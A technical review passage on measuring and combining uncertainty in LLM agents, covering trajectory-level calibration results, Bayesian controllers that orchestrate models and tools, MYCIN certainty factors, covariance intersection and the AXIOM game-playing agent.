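They also compare every estimate with a baseline, a logistic regression that uses only the step number. It can learn, for instance, that runs still going at step 5 usually fail. If an agent's stated confidence contains any useful information about how the task is going, it should predict the outcome better than this baseline. The baseline must not use the run's final length, since no monitor would have that information while the agent is working.

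### Short searches: HotpotQA

For the first test, an agent built on the same Qwen2.5 model answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one article. At each step the agent could search for an article or give its answer, and it had at most six steps. After each step it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right, for a total of 954 checkpoints. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

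| Estimate of success | TC-ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

The recalibration replaced each stated value with the success rate of similar values in other runs. The result looks almost perfect by TC-ECE alone. The step-number baseline comes next, but it hardly ranks the runs. The agent's own estimates ranked them slightly better than the step number but were less well calibrated. Neither difference remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for twelve comparisons, so this test doesn't show that asking the agent is better than counting its steps.

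The split by step shows what the pooled figures hide.

| Step | Runs | Average estimate | Success rate | Signed gap (points) | Signed gap after recalibration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

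The agent started out underconfident and became steadily more overconfident. In long runs it lowered its estimates from 84% at step 3 to 45% at step 6, but the success rate fell further, to 2 runs in 15. Recalibration on the pooled checkpoints widened the gap between confidence and success rate at the last two checkpoints, because it must apply the same correction to a stated 60% at step 1 and at step 6, and most of the data come from the first three steps.

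A stronger model did not solve the problem. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions. The model answered 71.7% correctly, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice that of the older model. It was overconfident at every step, which fits its poor calibration on Humanity's Last Exam. The average gap was 0.245 at early checkpoints and 0.608 at late ones, although there were only 13 late checkpoints. Its estimates still ranked the runs better than the step number did, but most runs were so short that the step number contained almost no information (AUROC 0.495).

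### Fifty steps in a simulated house

The HotpotQA runs averaged about three steps, too few to show what happens in long tasks, so Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks. They ran two smaller open-weight models with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of 512 runs, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 32% of 416. The testers abandoned three of the sixteen Llama batches because the simulator's planning program was too slow, so the Llama figures exclude them.

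That planning program can also compute how many steps remain to the goal, so it provides an objective label for each step. The most lenient label counts a step as correct if it doesn't increase the distance to the goal. Under that label, the product of Qwen's success rates over the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the actual chance of getting through them without a wrong step was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. Here the errors were positively correlated, so the product was too low, as the formula predicts. Qwen's measured correlation depended on the label, and was 0.035 under the lenient one and 0.395 under one that required progress toward the goal.

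The agents' stated estimates did badly in both runs.

| Estimate of success | Qwen: TC-ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Llama: TC-ECE | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

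In ALFWorld, the number of steps predicts failure well because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the limit. Llama's stated estimates ranked runs worse than chance, since higher estimates went with lower success. Recalibration could not fix this because the method can only keep the original order or merge values. Here it merged nearly all of them into a constant 0.11, the success rate across checkpoints. Like the office assistant's constant 0.65, the result is calibrated but can't rank the runs.

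Overconfidence about completing the task again increased over time. Qwen's signed gap went from −0.12 in the first ten steps to +0.42 in the last ten, and Llama's from +0.30 to +0.83. But both models were underconfident about their individual steps, and more so late in the run. A tester who checked only step confidence would conclude that these agents were underconfident and miss their growing overconfidence about the task.

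The first mistake usually came early, about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models' stated confidence in the action averaged about 0.85. In around 60% of these cases, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Undoing the damage used up too many of the 50 steps, so a warning near the end of the run would have come too late to help.

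These results come from one simulated environment and two fairly small models. Overconfidence grew as runs got longer in all four tests, including the one with Gemini.

### Averages, weights and spreading uncertainty

Stated estimates are only one source of information about a run. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can compute an uncertainty for every action and combine them. Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a trajectory as a sum:

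$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_i \left[\,U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{observation}_i)\,\right].$$

With entropy as the measure, this follows from the rules of probability. But total entropy is not the same as the risk of failure. An agent has high entropy when it is equally likely to choose either of two suitable flights, and low entropy when it is sure of the wrong one. Oh and colleagues also point out that agents can reduce uncertainty as they work, by asking the user or querying a database, so a simple average over the steps may describe a run poorly.

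They tested simple averages of the agent's uncertainty over its actions on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and changes records in a database. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the agent completes the task. Likelihood means the log probability of the agent's words, and entropy is the spread of its token probabilities.

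| Model and type of service | Tasks completed | Likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The AUROC scores range from 0.468 to 0.685, and many are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Only the results for GPT-4.1 on telecom showed a statistically significant relationship with success. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its scores there are very uncertain.

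A plain average gives every step the same weight. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns a weight for each step from the agent's situation and history, then adds up the weighted uncertainties. Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Their average is 0.27. If the third step is a payment and gets a weight of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others, the score rises to 0.50. If the third step only affects the wording of a greeting and gets a weight of 0.1, with 0.45 for each of the others, the score falls to 0.15.

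UProp, which Duan and colleagues proposed in the same year, tries to isolate uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. It samples several alternative decision paths and compares the actions that the model would take along them. If a change in an early decision leads to very different later actions, the later steps have inherited uncertainty from the early one. Mathematically, it uses the same mutual information that measures disagreement between models, and splits it by step:

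$$I(\theta; a_1,\dots,a_T) = \sum_t I(\theta; a_t \mid \text{history before } t).$$

Here θ stands for whatever the model is unsure about, and a_t is the action at step t. Each term measures how much one decision adds to the total, so a developer can see where the uncertainty entered. But sampling many paths takes much more computation than reading one run.

### Learning from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take a more statistical approach. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), turns the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, trained on runs with known outcomes, converts them into one probability of success:

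$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

where x contains the 48 numbers, and w and b are the learned weights and constant. A reduced version drops the numbers that add little. The simple model suits the small datasets that are typical for agents, and with 100 to 400 training runs it gave lower and steadier errors than neural networks.

The table compares the reduced version with confidence that the agent states itself. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

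| Test | Stated: ECE | Stated: AUROC | HTC: ECE | HTC: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC clearly improved both calibration and ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the large drop in ECE is weaker evidence of improvement, because HTC learned from labelled runs how rarely the agents succeed, and assigning that success rate to every run as its confidence would also give an ECE near zero. Ranking on that exam improved only from 0.614 to 0.644.

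The same distinction explains how HTC performs on a new task. A version trained on SimpleQA was slightly better calibrated on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 after direct training. Its AUROC was 0.645, practically the same as with direct training, so it still ranked runs by risk equally well, but its confidence scores were far from the overall success rate.

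Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA directly, and they present this as a step towards a universal reliability layer for agents. But its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686 for direct training, and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

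### Running the task again

If a developer can repeat a task, agreement between runs provides another signal of confidence. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared this signal with token probabilities and self-assessment for five models on τ²-bench and on BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions. For the agreement scores, each agent repeated every task three times with some randomness.

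One score compares the kinds of action in two runs, ignoring order and repetition. If one run searches, reads and books, while another searches, books and cancels, they share two of the four kinds of action used, so their agreement is 0.5. For another score, a separate language model judges whether two runs reached the same outcome. In self-assessment, the agent's own model reads the record of its run and judges whether it succeeded.

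| Source of confidence | Average AUROC | Extra work for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 | None |
| Self-assessment | 0.691 | One model call |
| Agreement of final messages | 0.603 | Three more runs |
| Agreement of actions | 0.705 | Three more runs |
| Agreement of outcomes, judged by a model | 0.686 | Three more runs and three model calls |

These averages use the best score of each type for each model and dataset, which favours types with many variants. Token probabilities did poorly despite having the most variants. The judged outcome had only one variant, so comparing its 0.686 with the 0.705 for actions understates how well it did.

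The results depended heavily on how token probabilities were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, taking the lowest value over all turns gave 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks. A developer who chose a rule based on one kind of task could therefore trust the wrong runs on another.

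Weighted scores inspired by SAUP did no better. The best averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, below chance and below the 0.53 from using only the last turn. This is weak evidence against SAUP itself, because Bouchard and Chauhan lacked the data needed to train its weights and adapted the method to a different kind of record.

Agreement between runs can mislead when most runs fail, because it often means that the agent failed in the same way several times. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and the AUROC for judged outcomes there was 0.34, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Repeating a task also repeats its effects, such as sending an email, so the method is mainly useful in a simulation or for tasks that leave nothing changed.

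### Does the score only measure length?

In many tasks, longer runs fail more often, and many trajectory scores change with the number of steps. The product of step confidences, for example, falls with every step unless the agent is completely certain. This is probably one reason the product ranked Qwen's ALFWorld runs about as well as the number of steps did. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that a score can seem to measure uncertainty when it mostly measures length.

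Their experiments show how large this effect can be. On HotpotQA, runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. A baseline given the final length had an AUROC of 0.645, higher than any estimate tested. With Llama on ALFWorld, adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC by about 0.22, to nearly 1, because a run that lasts 50 steps has almost certainly failed. Final length is therefore an excellent predictor, but it is known only after the run, when a warning is no longer useful.

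The objection applies to HTC, whose 48 numbers include the number of steps and the length of the text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that no single group of numbers did as well as a combination of groups. But length could also affect the other numbers, such as the total change in confidence over a run. The fairest test would compare HTC with a baseline that uses only length, among runs that have reached the same step. The objection applies less to the agreement of actions because it ignores repetition, though longer runs can still include more kinds of action.

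Even with a monitor that passed this test, deciding when to interrupt an agent would also require knowing how much a mistake matters. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected value of intervening minus that of letting the agent continue. Suppose that success is worth 1, a check by a person ensures success but reduces the value by 0.1, and the agent has a 0.4 chance of being wrong. If the agent is about to rename a file, and having to undo a mistake reduces the value by 0.05, continuing has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.98, which is better than the 0.9 from checking. If it is about to send a confidential email, and a mistake makes the result worth 0, continuing has an expected value of only 0.6, so the agent should wait for the check.

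## A Bayesian controller over language models and tools

Deciding whether an agent should continue or wait for a check requires a single estimate of the risk, but the evidence may come from several models and tools. One way to combine this evidence is to have every source report on the same numerical scale, as the medical program MYCIN tried to do in the 1970s.

### Certainty factors in MYCIN

MYCIN diagnosed meningitis and blood infections with if-then rules. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how much its evidence should change belief in its conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b − ab. Two factors of 0.6 therefore gave 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84.

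The 0.84 measures how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is. David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) explains certainty factors in terms of the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. MYCIN's rule follows exactly from Bayes' rule if a positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ. A factor of 0.6 then means that the evidence multiplies the odds by 2.5. Two such pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 6.25, and (6.25 − 1)/6.25 is 0.84. If the infection had a probability of 10% before this evidence, it now has a probability of 41%, and if it started at 50%, it is now at 86%.

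Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman's later review, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that this is almost impossible when there are more than two competing hypotheses. Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C, and that fever and rash are both common in B, both rare in C, and independent within each disease. Among patients without A, a fever makes B more likely, which makes a rash more likely too.

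The experts who supplied the factors also had no precise definition of them. Interviewers asked questions such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis, and the answers roughly corresponded to the probability of the disease given the evidence. Suppose one doctor thinks a test result raises the probability from 10% to 60%, and another thinks it leaves the probability at 60%. Both might answer 0.6, but the correct factors are 0.93 and 0. Numbers from different sources are comparable only if every source uses the same definition.

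MYCIN still performed as well as specialists. Heckerman cites an analysis in which changing the certainty factors had little effect on MYCIN's performance, so its success is not evidence that the factors were accurate. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended replacing certainty factors with belief networks, which record how propositions depend on each other.

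### Keeping the posterior outside the models

In *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose leaving language models and tools as black boxes and putting the probability calculations in a separate controller. The controller holds a posterior over a few quantities that matter to the task. It updates the posterior with each message, using a model of the sender's reliability, and makes another call only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

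A language model's token probabilities can't easily replace this posterior, because they concern words rather than the task's outcome. A model can be almost certain of the next line of code even when the whole program is likely to fail.

In their main example, the task is to write a Python function. One agent writes the code, another retrieves similar examples, a safety checker looks for dangerous operations, and a test runner executes the unit tests. The controller tracks the probability that the current code will pass all its tests. After a message z from source i, it updates this probability with

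$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \propto r_{\text{old}}(y)\; p_i(z \mid y)^{\alpha_i},$$

where y is either "passes" or "fails", p_i(z | y) is how often that source sends such a message in each case, and α_i is a reliability weight. With a weight of 1, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the code has a 0.4 chance of passing, and a reviewing model approves 80% of working code and 30% of faulty code. Its approval would raise the probability to 0.64, and its rejection would lower it to 0.16. If working code is worth 100 and running the full tests costs 50, running them immediately has an expected value of 40 − 50 = −10, so the controller should stop. If it requests a review first, the reviewer has a 0.5 chance of approving the code, and testing would then be worth 64 − 50 = 14. The review therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 14 = 7, and the controller should request it if it costs less than 7.

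Many messages are free text and have no obvious likelihood. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest training a model on past tasks to convert each message into a probability of success, then dividing that probability by the base rate to find how much the message should change the controller's belief. Without this division, the controller would count the base rate twice.

*Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026) describes a related problem in hiring. A language model may implicitly use a base rate of about 50% for qualified applicants when the real rate is 5% to 10%. If it gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of being qualified from that base rate, the evidence has multiplied the odds by 4. With a true base rate of 5%, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.17.

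### Diagnosing an outage and choosing an agent

The controller can also track several competing explanations. In a second example from Papamarkou and colleagues, agents discuss whether a production system failed because of a memory leak, a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of operations) or a change in an outside service. Suppose one agent finds rising memory use in the logs, which has a probability of 0.6 if the cause is a memory leak, 0.2 if it is a race condition and 0.1 if it is an outside change. Another agent reports that no recent code change affects memory use, which has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 under the same three causes.

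| Cause | Before any report | After the log report | After both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Race condition | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Outside service | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

After the log report alone, the controller would have favoured the memory leak. After both reports, no cause has a probability above one half, so the controller might run another diagnostic tool or call an engineer. A quick and harmless remedy for a memory leak may also be worth trying, even though a leak has a probability of 0.33 and isn't the most probable cause. Because these probabilities always add up to 1, the controller can become confident in a wrong cause if the true one isn't on the list.

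In a third example, a router learns from past tasks how often each agent succeeds on each kind of request. Suppose one agent has succeeded on 8 of 10 similar tasks and a newer one on 1 of 2. With a uniform prior, their estimated success rates are 0.75 and 0.5, but the newer agent still has an 18% chance of being better. The router can give the newer agent the next task with that probability, a rule known as Thompson sampling. *KABB*, a system presented in 2025, uses a version of this rule to choose among expert agents.

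Papamarkou and colleagues list seven properties that such a controller should have:

1. It treats benefits and costs as parts of the model, which can be uncertain and change with feedback.
2. It improves decisions while adding little delay or memory use.
3. It summarises the history of the interaction in a compact belief.
4. It accepts messages from people and from other agents as evidence.
5. It fits the structured interfaces that developers already use.
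6. It works with images, audio and video as well as text.
7. It gives users simple controls, such as a confidence threshold, that require no knowledge of Bayesian methods.

The third property can conflict with careful use of evidence. If the controller stores only its current probability, it can't detect whether a new report repeats something it has already counted, so it also needs to record where its evidence came from.

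### When several sources repeat the same evidence

As with the office assistant's two checks, two reports that each multiply the odds by 4 raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.94 if they are independent, but only to 0.80 if one copies the other. In a similar example from Heckerman's review, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl all come from the same source. Under MYCIN's rule, they would count as three separate pieces of evidence.

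Agents can create this problem by exchanging confidence levels. Suppose two agents have read the same document and each holds odds of 4 to 1. If each treats the other's report as new evidence, both reach 16 to 1 after one exchange and 256 to 1 after two, although neither has learned anything. To avoid this, an agent should send only the change in its odds due to new evidence, and identify the source of that evidence.

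Labelling sources doesn't help when agents have similar training and make the same mistakes for reasons nobody recorded. The agents can then reach a false consensus because they share an error. Suppose each agent approves 80% of working code and 20% of faulty code. Suppose also that shared training makes all of them give the same verdict on 10% of tasks, and that their verdicts are independent on the rest. The table shows the probability that the code works if every agent approves it, starting from even odds.

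| Agents that all approve | If always independent | With a shared verdict on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.82 |

When agents share a verdict on some tasks, unanimous approval from twenty agents is weaker evidence that the code works than unanimous approval from four. Twenty independent agents would rarely all approve even working code, so unanimous approval mostly shows that the task was one with a shared verdict. A controller that assumes independence would assign a probability close to 1 that the code works.

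The reliability weights in the update rule can reduce this error. With a weight of 0.5 on each of two reports, the factors become 4^0.5 × 4^0.5 = 4, which gives 0.80, the right answer if one report copies the other. If the reports were independent, these weights discard half of the evidence. Weights of 0.75 give 0.89 and may suit partly dependent sources.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest calculating the weights from each source's past errors, but their formula has two problems. It adds up a source's losses over all the tasks on which the controller consulted it, so a reliable source can lose weight because the controller uses it often. Averaging the losses would fix this. The formula also divides a fixed total weight among all available sources. If ten equally good sources share a total weight of 1, a report from one of them that should raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.80 raises it only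 to 0.53. Papamarkou and colleagues also allow developers to tune the weights on held-out tasks, which seems safer.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine measurements from several sensors face the same problem when they don't know how the errors are correlated. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, gives a cautious answer. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with error variances P₁ and P₂, the combined estimate x and its variance P are

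$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad x = P\left(\frac{\omega x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)x_2}{P_2}\right),$$

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. For quantities with several dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances.

The usual formula for independent errors adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ without weights, so two estimates with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5. But if one estimate copies the other, the true variance is still 1, and covariance intersection gives this value for any ω.

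The method stays cautious because P allows for the worst possible correlation. The combined error is largest when the two errors always move together, and its variance is then

$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{P_1}} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{P_2}}\right)^2 \le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}\right) = P.$$

The inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The stated variance can therefore be too large, but it is never too small if neither P₁ nor P₂ is too small.

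For a single quantity, the smallest P comes from keeping the more precise estimate and ignoring the other. Combining helps when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor measures an object's position with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another has these variances reversed. With ω at 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction. The formula for independent errors would give 0.8, which is better if the errors are independent but overconfident if they are not.

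For Gaussian distributions, covariance intersection raises the two distributions to the powers ω and 1 − ω and multiplies them. Reliability weights that add up to 1 combine reports from language models in a similar way, but without the same guarantee against overconfidence. Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of working code and 20% of faulty code. They approve exactly the same faulty programs but never reject the same working one. Programs approved by both reviewers then make up 60% of working code and 20% of faulty code, so joint approval multiplies the odds that the code works by 3. Starting from even odds, the correct probability is 0.75, but weights that add up to 1 multiply the odds by 4 and give 0.80.

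### Is an explicit posterior necessary?

Many developers coordinate agents with prompts and fixed workflows. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that this works well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that lacking an explicit posterior holds these systems back. But they argue that fixed rules become harder to design as tasks get longer, tools multiply and sources become correlated.

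Recent tests give each side some support. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but came close to the exact posterior over ten pieces of evidence when they reasoned first. With code execution, they could also handle problems with no exact formula. A capable model may therefore be able to do the controller's arithmetic, but it would still need measured error rates for its sources, which reasoning alone can't supply.

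The evidence on long tasks is less encouraging. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief updates moved further from Bayes' rule over repeated games. In Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, the internal updates started at about the right size but later became too small. This supports the argument about longer tasks, though newer models may do better.

Another objection is that a system can learn to make good decisions without calculating a posterior. Reinforcement learning can reward useful tool calls directly, and worst-case methods choose actions that remain acceptable under every plausible condition. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025), for example, trains a policy that decides when a cheap model should pass a question to a more expensive one. The policy minimises cost while aiming for a chosen coverage rate for its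 set of answers.

Papamarkou and colleagues agree that good decisions don't always require a posterior. They argue that a posterior helps when the system must decide whether more information is worth its cost, or when to ask a person. An explicit probability also makes it easier to change the costs later. In the code example, if the full tests become cheaper, the controller can recalculate its decision immediately, but a policy trained on the old costs may need retraining.

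Some researchers instead want to make the language models themselves Bayesian, by keeping a distribution over their parameters. Papamarkou and colleagues think this takes too much computation for now. They argue that even if it succeeded, the system would still need to weigh uncertainty about the task against the costs of acting.

### Early implementations

Some recent systems use parts of the design that Papamarkou and colleagues propose. *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the hidden reliability of each response and uses the estimate to manage a limited budget.

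Amin tested a Bayesian system on 1,000 résumés with five language models. The system could pay $150 for a phone screen before deciding whether to pay $2,500 for an interview. He reports that it reduced total costs by $294,000, or 34%, compared with the best single model. Using several models accounted for 51% of the savings and sequential updating for 43%, so the comparison with a single model overstates the benefit of the Bayesian updates. (The reported shares add up to more than 100% when the phone screens are included, so the effects overlap.)

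*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with six code-writing models and nine benchmarks. Three cheap critics (a syntax check, public tests and a reviewing language model) each return "pass" or "fail". The controller updates the probability that the code is correct, then chooses whether to consult another critic, generate new code, run an expensive final test or stop. The best policy depended mainly on the cost of the final test.

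| Cost of the final test, as a share of the reward | Policy that usually did best |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Run the final test every time |
| About 0.1 to 1 | Run it if the public tests pass |
| About 1 or more | Bayesian controller |

The controller's advantage in the last row is less impressive than it seems. When the final test costs more than the reward, running it loses money even if the code is certain to be correct, so the best policy is to do nothing. The Bayesian controller can choose this, but none of the rival policies is to do nothing.

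The same problem affects a result on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, where the final test cost 90 and correct code was worth 100. Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempt was correct 21.4% of the time, so testing every first attempt would lose an average of 68.6, while doing nothing would lose nothing. The Bayesian controllers clearly beat always testing, but that alone doesn't show that they used the critics' evidence well.

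The evidence is better that the posterior ranks code by its chance of being correct. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues measured how well different scores identified faulty code on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The posterior averaged 0.866, compared with 0.801 for the probability of the generated text and 0.795 for the share of tool checks that succeeded. The posterior led clearly on the hard problems, but the share of successful checks did slightly better on the medium ones. The test measures ranking, so it doesn't show whether the posterior is calibrated.

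Calibration may be difficult because a critic's reliability varies widely between tasks. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues measure reliability as the share of correct code a critic passes minus the share of faulty code it passes. For code by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reviewing model scored 0.965 on a bug-fixing benchmark but −0.097 on medium LiveCodeBench problems, where it passed a larger share of the faulty code than of the correct code. A controller that used the first score for the second task would treat the reviewer's approval as strong evidence that the code was correct, when approval made that slightly less likely.

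The controller also updates on each critic separately, as if their errors were independent. Some aren't, since code that doesn't parse will fail both the syntax check and the public tests. Treating the two failures as independent evidence makes the controller too confident that the code is faulty.

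## AXIOM: a game-playing agent with one kind of uncertainty in every component

A controller over black-box models has to measure how reliable each model is before it can interpret that model's messages. If every component is a probability model, the components can exchange probabilities directly. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which learns simple video games from screen pixels.

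### Four mixture models

AXIOM's four components are all mixture models. A mixture model treats each observation as coming from one of several clusters and gives the probability that the observation belongs to each one.

| Component | What it sorts into clusters | Maximum clusters | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot model | Pixels, by colour and position | 32 | The state of each object, with its uncertainty |
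| Identity model | Objects, by colour and shape | 32 | The type of each object |
| Transition model | Movements from one frame to the next | 500 | The next state of each object |
| Recurrent model | Situations that an object can be in | 5,000 | Probabilities for the next movement and the reward |

The slot model finds the objects in an image of 210 × 160 pixels by giving each pixel a probability of belonging to each object. Ten numbers describe an object's state: its position, velocity, colour, width and height, and how long it has been out of sight. The slot model represents this state as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so its output includes a variance for each number.

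The identity model then sorts the objects into types. If two yellow squares belong to the same type, whatever AXIOM learns about how one moves also applies to the other.

In the transition model, each cluster is one simple pattern of movement, such as falling or moving left. The pattern predicts an object's next state from its current state x:

$$x_{\text{next}} = D\,x + b + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix D and the vector b differ from one pattern to the next, and all objects share the same set of patterns.

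The recurrent model handles interactions and selects the pattern. It compares an object's current situation with situations it has stored, using the object's position and velocity, its type, the nearest object's type and distance, and the player's action. Each stored situation has its own probabilities for the next movement and the reward. If ρ_m is the probability that the current situation belongs to cluster m, and a_{m,l} is the probability of movement l in that cluster, then

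$$P(\text{movement } l) = \sum_m \rho_m\, a_{m,l}.$$

Suppose a ball near the paddle has a 0.8 probability of being in a "hit" situation, where it bounces upwards 90% of the time, and a 0.2 probability of being in a "miss" situation, where it never does. The probability of an upward bounce is then 0.72.

The recurrent model also tracks how much evidence supports each probability. It stores a Dirichlet distribution, a second-order distribution that works like a set of counts. In AXIOM, each possible reward starts with a count of 1. If there are three possible rewards (−1, 0 and +1) and the first event in a cluster earns +1, the counts become 1, 1 and 2, so the estimated probability of +1 is 0.5. After ten such events, it is 11/13, or about 0.85. A new event changes the estimate less after ten events than after one.

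Some parameters have fixed values instead of posteriors. When AXIOM adds a movement pattern, it fixes the pattern's D and b, and from then on learns only how common the pattern is. It also fixes the noise in the transition model at a variance of 2 for every number in the state.

### Where the approximations enter

Exact Bayesian updating of all four components together would take too much computation. AXIOM uses variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to minimise the free energy

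$$F = E_q[\ln q(\text{unknowns}) - \ln p(\text{unknowns}, \text{pixels})].$$

F is lowest when q equals the true posterior, but AXIOM's q usually can't equal it because it treats many of the unknowns as independent of each other, including the states of different objects, the state and type of a single object, and states at different times.

This independence can make the system overconfident. Suppose the positions of two objects each have a true variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The best approximation that treats them as independent gives each a variance of only 0.19, so a 95% interval for either position contains the true value 61% of the time.

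AXIOM also loses some uncertainty between components. It gives the recurrent model a single type for an object's nearest neighbour instead of the probability of each type. If the neighbour is a bomb with probability 0.6 and a fruit with probability 0.4, the recurrent model receives only "bomb". AXIOM works forward through the game one frame at a time, so it can't use a later frame to correct its estimate of an earlier one.

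### How the components grow and merge

Every component starts small and adds clusters when its existing ones explain an observation badly. AXIOM computes the expected log probability density of the observation under each cluster. If the best value is below a threshold, it creates a new cluster at that observation. In theory the threshold is

$$\tau = \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha,$$

where p₀(y) is the density of observation y under an empty cluster and α controls how readily the component grows. In the experiments, the recurrent model used a threshold of −10. A situation whose best match scored −7 would join that cluster, and one that scored −14 would start a new one.

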